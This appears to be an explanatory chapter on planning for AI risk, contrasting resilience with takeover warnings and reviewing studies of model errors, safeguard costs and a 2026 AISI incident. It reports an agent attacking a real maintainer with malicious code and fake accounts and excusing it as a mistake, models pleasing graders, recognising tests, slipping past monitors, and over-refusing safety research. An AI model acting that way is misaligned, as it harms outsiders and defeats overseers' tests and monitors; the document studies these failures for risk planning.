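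In place of such calculations, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means preparing to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. Many of these measures, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not AI becomes an adversary. Others, such as competition and openly released models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this risk but favour these measures, partly because they distrust concentrated power. Restricting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain such a system but would leave everyone dependent on those few. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, since one policy spreads control of AI and the other concentrates it.

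Their later work applies this to misuse. A company may take years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal doesn't have to wait. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* therefore bases its case on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and it accepts that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with its writers about jobs but thinks that AI's unforeseen dangers justify unusual government powers. It argues that restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because openly available models are close behind the best ones. It concedes that this delay may make some modest restrictions worthwhile if defenders use the time.

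Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a sharp break, for example through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan regular tests for that possibility. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended research. The three researchers say that alignment is only one part of a broad set of defences and that resilience "must become central".

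### Christiano's warning

Christiano expects the break that Narayanan treats as an exception, possibly very soon. He runs the Alignment Research Center, previously led AI safety at a US government institute, and helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the AI Safety Foundation's Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

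*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the risk is lower, because governments may slow development down.

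In an interview a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nothing slows development. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. In an earlier interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of very powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

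These are one expert's judgements, and a planner should not treat them like the measured frequency of floods. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about ungrounded probabilities applies fully both to these judgements and to confident claims that the risk is negligible. Still, a large change of mind by someone who knows the field this well is some evidence that the danger has grown.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion of whether rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%, but they agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case.

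### What would make an AI system an adversary

Christiano's forecast combines claims about how quickly AI will improve with claims about how it will behave. Whether worst-case planning is appropriate depends on the behaviour, which can be broken down into four questions: whether a system observes defences, whether it adapts to them, whether its aims are opposed to ours, and whether people could recover from a mistake.

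The least disputed argument is that AI systems may behave differently when they are observed. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's statement that AI systems can notice tests and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that leading models have shown some deception. This doesn't prove hostility, since drivers also slow down for speed cameras without meaning any harm, but it does make good test results less reassuring. In the earlier example, passing a test lowered the chance that a model was hostile from 10% to 2.2%. If hostile models recognised that test nine times in ten and behaved well whenever they did, the chance would fall only to 9.3%.

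Some evidence also suggests that AI systems can adapt. In one British test, which Field describes, an AI agent turned to deception after it met human resistance. But finding another way to finish a task is much easier than tracking a whole society's defences and defeating them over months, and Christiano's warning requires something closer to the latter. He suggests that a sufficiently capable system could recruit human allies, exploit conflicts between governments and companies, and leave the public unsure who was to blame. Whether systems will become that capable depends on how AI progresses, which evidence about their present motives cannot settle.

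The most contested claim is that AI systems will have aims opposed to ours. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued that current methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of alien drives, that the world these systems would most prefer has almost no value for humans, and that superintelligent systems could bring it about. Each of these claims needs its own support. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, disagreed about how much it matters that present systems mostly seem "pretty nice". That is evidence about how these systems behave while people can still correct them, but weaker evidence about systems that no longer depend on people.

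An AI system could come into conflict with people without hating them. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, argues that an agent trained to maximise its long-term reward has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward, which requires blocking human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents trained on a single goal to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, like the boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points. This describes older game-playing agents fairly, but it is a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of much more capable ones.

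If Cohen is right, the conflict would be over control, and harm to people would be a by-product. Such a system would be more like the saboteur with its own aims than one who wants the largest possible loss. The worst-case assumption would suit decisions about whether people can correct or shut down the system, but it would be too pessimistic for most of the system's other work, where its aims may not conflict with its users' at all.

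Narayanan and Kapoor's approach relies on recovering from mistakes. When systems fail at small tasks, people notice and improve the defences. Christiano fears a "catastrophic and irreversible" loss of control, as he wrote when he joined OpenAI's board. He also thinks that AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that developers may already lack good enough "brakes". If a company stopped to fix a problem, thieves or foreign governments might steal its work and continue. He therefore wants to stop training larger and smarter models now, until developers and governments can slow down later.

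Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that controls on AI could permanently expand government power over what people may build and publish. This is a better argument against permanent licensing than against a temporary pause, which governments can end if the danger proves imaginary. A pause would still delay whatever good the next models might do, and companies would have to trust governments to end it.

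## Evidence on how AI systems fail and what safeguards cost

An AI system that fails by chance should make different mistakes when it repeats the same task, while one pursuing a wrong goal should keep making the same mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to measure how much of several AI models' error was inconsistent.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

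Suppose the harbour asks a model many times to predict the same high tide. The average forecast is 3 centimetres too high, and the individual forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. The average squared error is then 3² + 4² = 25. In general,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the error of the average answer and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. Here it is 16/25, or 64%. A share of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a share of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent direction.

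They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks came from four existing sets:

- GPQA, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions;
- MMLU, which tests general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result;
- a set of safety questions, including some about how a model would react to being disconnected.

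As models reasoned longer or took more actions, inconsistency accounted for a larger share of their error. The pattern also appeared among answers to the same question, so it isn't just a result of harder questions taking longer. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question were much less consistent than those with less, although they were about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. They also made fewer mistakes overall, so a rise in the share of error that comes from inconsistency doesn't mean that a model has become less reliable. For example, if a better tide model cut the squared bias from 9 to 0.9 and the variance from 16 to 8, its total error would fall from 25 to 8.9, but variance's share would rise from 64% to 90%.

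Hägele and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with a known goal. They trained models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function step by step. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the harbour averages 16 independent tide forecasts, the variance falls from 16 to 1 but the squared bias stays at 9. Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini had the same effect. An agent acting in the real world often can't average several attempts, because it can't take back a message or an order it has already sent.

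Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If that is right, much of what engineers know about unreliable machines should apply to AI.

### Rare failures and wrong goals

The experiments are a weak guide to the most serious risks. The models date from 2025, and most tasks had a clear right answer, so the models had probably learned a goal close to the intended one. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate when developers specify the goal badly. They therefore think research has become more important on badly specified goals and on *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its makers wanted.

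The measure also works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a system either behaves well (0) or does something harmful (1), and that it does harm in a fraction p of its attempts at the same task. The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p, so variance's share is 1 − p. A system that did harm once in a thousand attempts would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, even if it carefully planned each harmful act in pursuit of the same goal. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a system's harmful acts are planned or erratic.

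A rare failure could still do most of the harm. Suppose that in a million tasks a system makes 20,000 random mistakes, each doing 1 unit of harm, and once pursues a harmful aim, doing 1 million units. That one failure out of 20,001 causes about 98% of the harm, but an average over ordinary tasks would barely reflect it.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tested them with open internet access and some safety filters switched off.

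During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The model had first tried permitted methods, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model passed the problem off as an honest mistake and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

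Human error contributed. XenoSpectrum reports that some of the test's instructions were faulty and barred the model from using the network it needed for the intended solution. That explains why the model got stuck, but not why it responded by deceiving a stranger.

How often such incidents happen depends heavily on the circumstances. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of roughly one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four cases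 and no others as severe.

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the one in five includes less serious actions. In most of those 481 million records, the model probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone. A planner who took one in 120 million as the chance of an attack would badly underestimate the danger in a hard task with internet access and a blocked route, while using one in five would overestimate it for almost all other tasks.

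### Whether the model was mistaken

Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

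When asked separately, with about four of these statements included, Mythos 5 responded more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16 statements included, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that explicitly ruled out attacking reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

By the bias and variance measure, the model's attacks were entirely consistent when it attacked in all 25 runs. With the clearer instruction, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, and the error-incoherence was 88%. The rarer attacks therefore looked more like noise, although the model was doing the same thing for apparently the same reason.

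Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and none for thinking the maintainer was real. A system that was just bad at judging evidence would presumably make mistakes in both directions. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they don't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

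There is little sign that the models had any intent to hurt anyone. In the replayed runs where they attacked, they explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but unlike a storm, Mythos 5 searched for a way around each obstacle, as a saboteur with its own aims would.

Other models showed some of the same behaviour. In the replayed incident, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in three of them.

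To find out how general the problem was, the institute also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them:

| Model | Runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
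| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack to be wrong or outside its instructions, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might go ahead with the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the two later OpenAI models.

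Earlier tests had given little warning. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in the institute's scenarios Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of 200 runs, and its rate might otherwise have been higher.

### Learning to please the grader

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusions let it finish a task. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied a related effect in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

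This is the kind of consistent error that the Hot Mess experiments mostly excluded. A model that has learned to please graders looks well behaved as long as graders and users want the same thing. Its errors appear only when their wishes conflict, and they all favour the grader. The study doesn't show how often released models behave this way, because developers normally add safety training, but it does suggest that longer training can make a model's errors more systematic.

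*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other troubling behaviour by leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such case studies show what models can do, but they can't show how likely models are to do it, which a planner needs to know.

### Systems that recognise a test

The newer Anthropic models in the table attacked far less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. The newer models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised it in only 2% of its runs.

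Awareness of being tested has since increased further. The institute reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring action. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings, and a judge model decided whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic reports little or nothing about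 how the choices changed. This is a fair criticism, because a model that became more careful would need the opposite correction from one that became more reckless.

The institute's test may exaggerate the danger, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real work. It may also understate the danger, because a model that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results from its software tools were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. But models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI measurement in which 0.76% of a model's internal work showed awareness of a simulation. They therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in tests seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

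### Why clean tests prove less than they seem to

Engineers usually estimate a failure rate by treating tests as independent draws from the same distribution as real use. If a system fails in a fraction f of tasks, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a system has a 1% failure rate, its chance of passing 300 independent tests without a failure is about 5%. An engineer who sees no failures in 300 such tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

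Now suppose the system recognises 96% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 12 of the 300 tests then provide any information about its behaviour in real use. Twelve clean results are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a failure rate of up to 22%. Ten times as many tests, all with clean results, would lower that limit to about 2.5%, provided that the unrecognised tests resemble real work. If the system recognised every test, running more would not lower the limit.

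This example is deliberately extreme, since nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves well only when it suspects a test, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact figure. Inspecting a dam doesn't make it stronger that day. When an AI system behaves differently under test, however, the planner's decision to test it changes the outcome, so the environment is at least reactive, even if the system has no hostile aims.

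Several layers of defence may also fail together. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, only 1% get past both. But if the same misleading explanation gets harmful actions past both monitors, the figure could stay at 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor probably wouldn't have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

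None of this shows that current models conceal a lasting hostile plan. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment present everywhere from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It judges an unknown, severe form of the first kind to be very unlikely, but lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. Mythos 5's conduct looks more like context-dependent misalignment. A planner facing that kind can still learn a good deal from tests, but only about situations similar to those tested.

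### The measured price of guarding against misuse

The best figures on the downsides of safeguards concern misuse by people, where adversaries clearly exist but are rare among users. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, focusing on help with dangerous weapons.

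In a test on 10,000 artificial attacks, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and added about 1% to computing costs. The successor saves money by running cheap checks on all conversations and sending only the suspicious ones to a more expensive check.

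Whether such a safeguard is worthwhile depends on how many users are attackers. Suppose one request in a million is a real attempt to get dangerous help, a wrongful refusal costs the user $1 in lost time, and an ordinary answer costs 1 cent to compute. For each million requests, the costs are then:

| Safeguard | Wrongful refusals | Cost to refused users | Extra computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
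| 2025 classifiers | 3,800 | $3,800 | $2,370 | $6,170 |
| 2026 successor | 500 | $500 | $100 | $600 |

If one request in a million is an attack, a safeguard that lowers an attack's chance of success by about 82 percentage points, as the first one did in the test, prevents about 0.82 successful attacks per million requests. The 2025 classifiers are worth using if a successful attack does more than about $7,600 of harm on average. If the successor protects equally well, its threshold is about $740. Either safeguard would easily be worth using to prevent help with a weapon that could kill thousands. If only one request in a billion were an attack, the thresholds would rise to $7.6 million and $740,000, and the successor's lower cost would matter much more.

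A success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks understates what a determined person can do. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, someone who made 16 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also learn from their failures. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels of the first system, and one found a general method that worked on every level. About 1,700 hours of attacks on its successor revealed one serious weakness. These results come closer than the 4.4% rate to measuring protection against real attackers, though challenge participants may be less motivated or more skilled.

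### Refusals that averages conceal

An average refusal rate gives little information about who gets refused. A weapons classifier will almost never block someone asking for a recipe, but it may repeatedly block a chemist or a security engineer. If a million requests led to 500 wrongful refusals, and all of them were among the 1% of requests about chemistry, then 5% of chemistry requests would be wrongly refused.

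A model's own training can also make it refuse too much, even without a classifier. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused legitimate research tasks. The only harm observed in those tests came from this excessive caution, which hindered safety researchers.

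This doesn't show that the models needed less safety training overall. A model that refuses too often on safety research may still be too willing in a cyber test, as the attack rates above suggest. Developers would have to make each judgement more accurate, since making models more or less cautious everywhere would reduce one error but increase the other.

### Costs that nobody has measured well

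Containing a system also makes tests less informative. According to Anthropic, the institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders even if the model misbehaves, which UK AISI describes as essential. But a closed test is less like real work, and a capable model may find it easier to recognise as a test. Nobody has quantified how much information is lost.

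Refusal rates also don't measure what users do after a refusal. Rephrasing a question to get an answer takes a minute, but giving up on useful research may be a far greater loss. Some attackers will also move to openly available models without the same safeguards, as terrorists moved from hijacking to kidnapping, so the number of attacks blocked on one service overstates the benefit.

The largest unmeasured loss from safeguards is probably the delay of a model's benefits. If a safety review holds back a model for three months, patients may wait three months longer for a treatment the model would have helped find. To estimate that loss, we would need to know which discoveries the model would have made, how soon people would have used them, and whether older models could have done the same work. The benefits of the review are equally hard to estimate, because they depend on which failures it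 would find and how much harm those failures would have done.

The value lost to robust planning is easy to calculate for a knapsack problem because a computer can solve it with and without protection. The same calculation is impossible for a pause in AI development, because nobody can observe the next year both with and without one. Comparing companies or countries with different rules could give a partial answer, but they also differ in money, talent and access to computing, and a discovery made in one place soon benefits the others.
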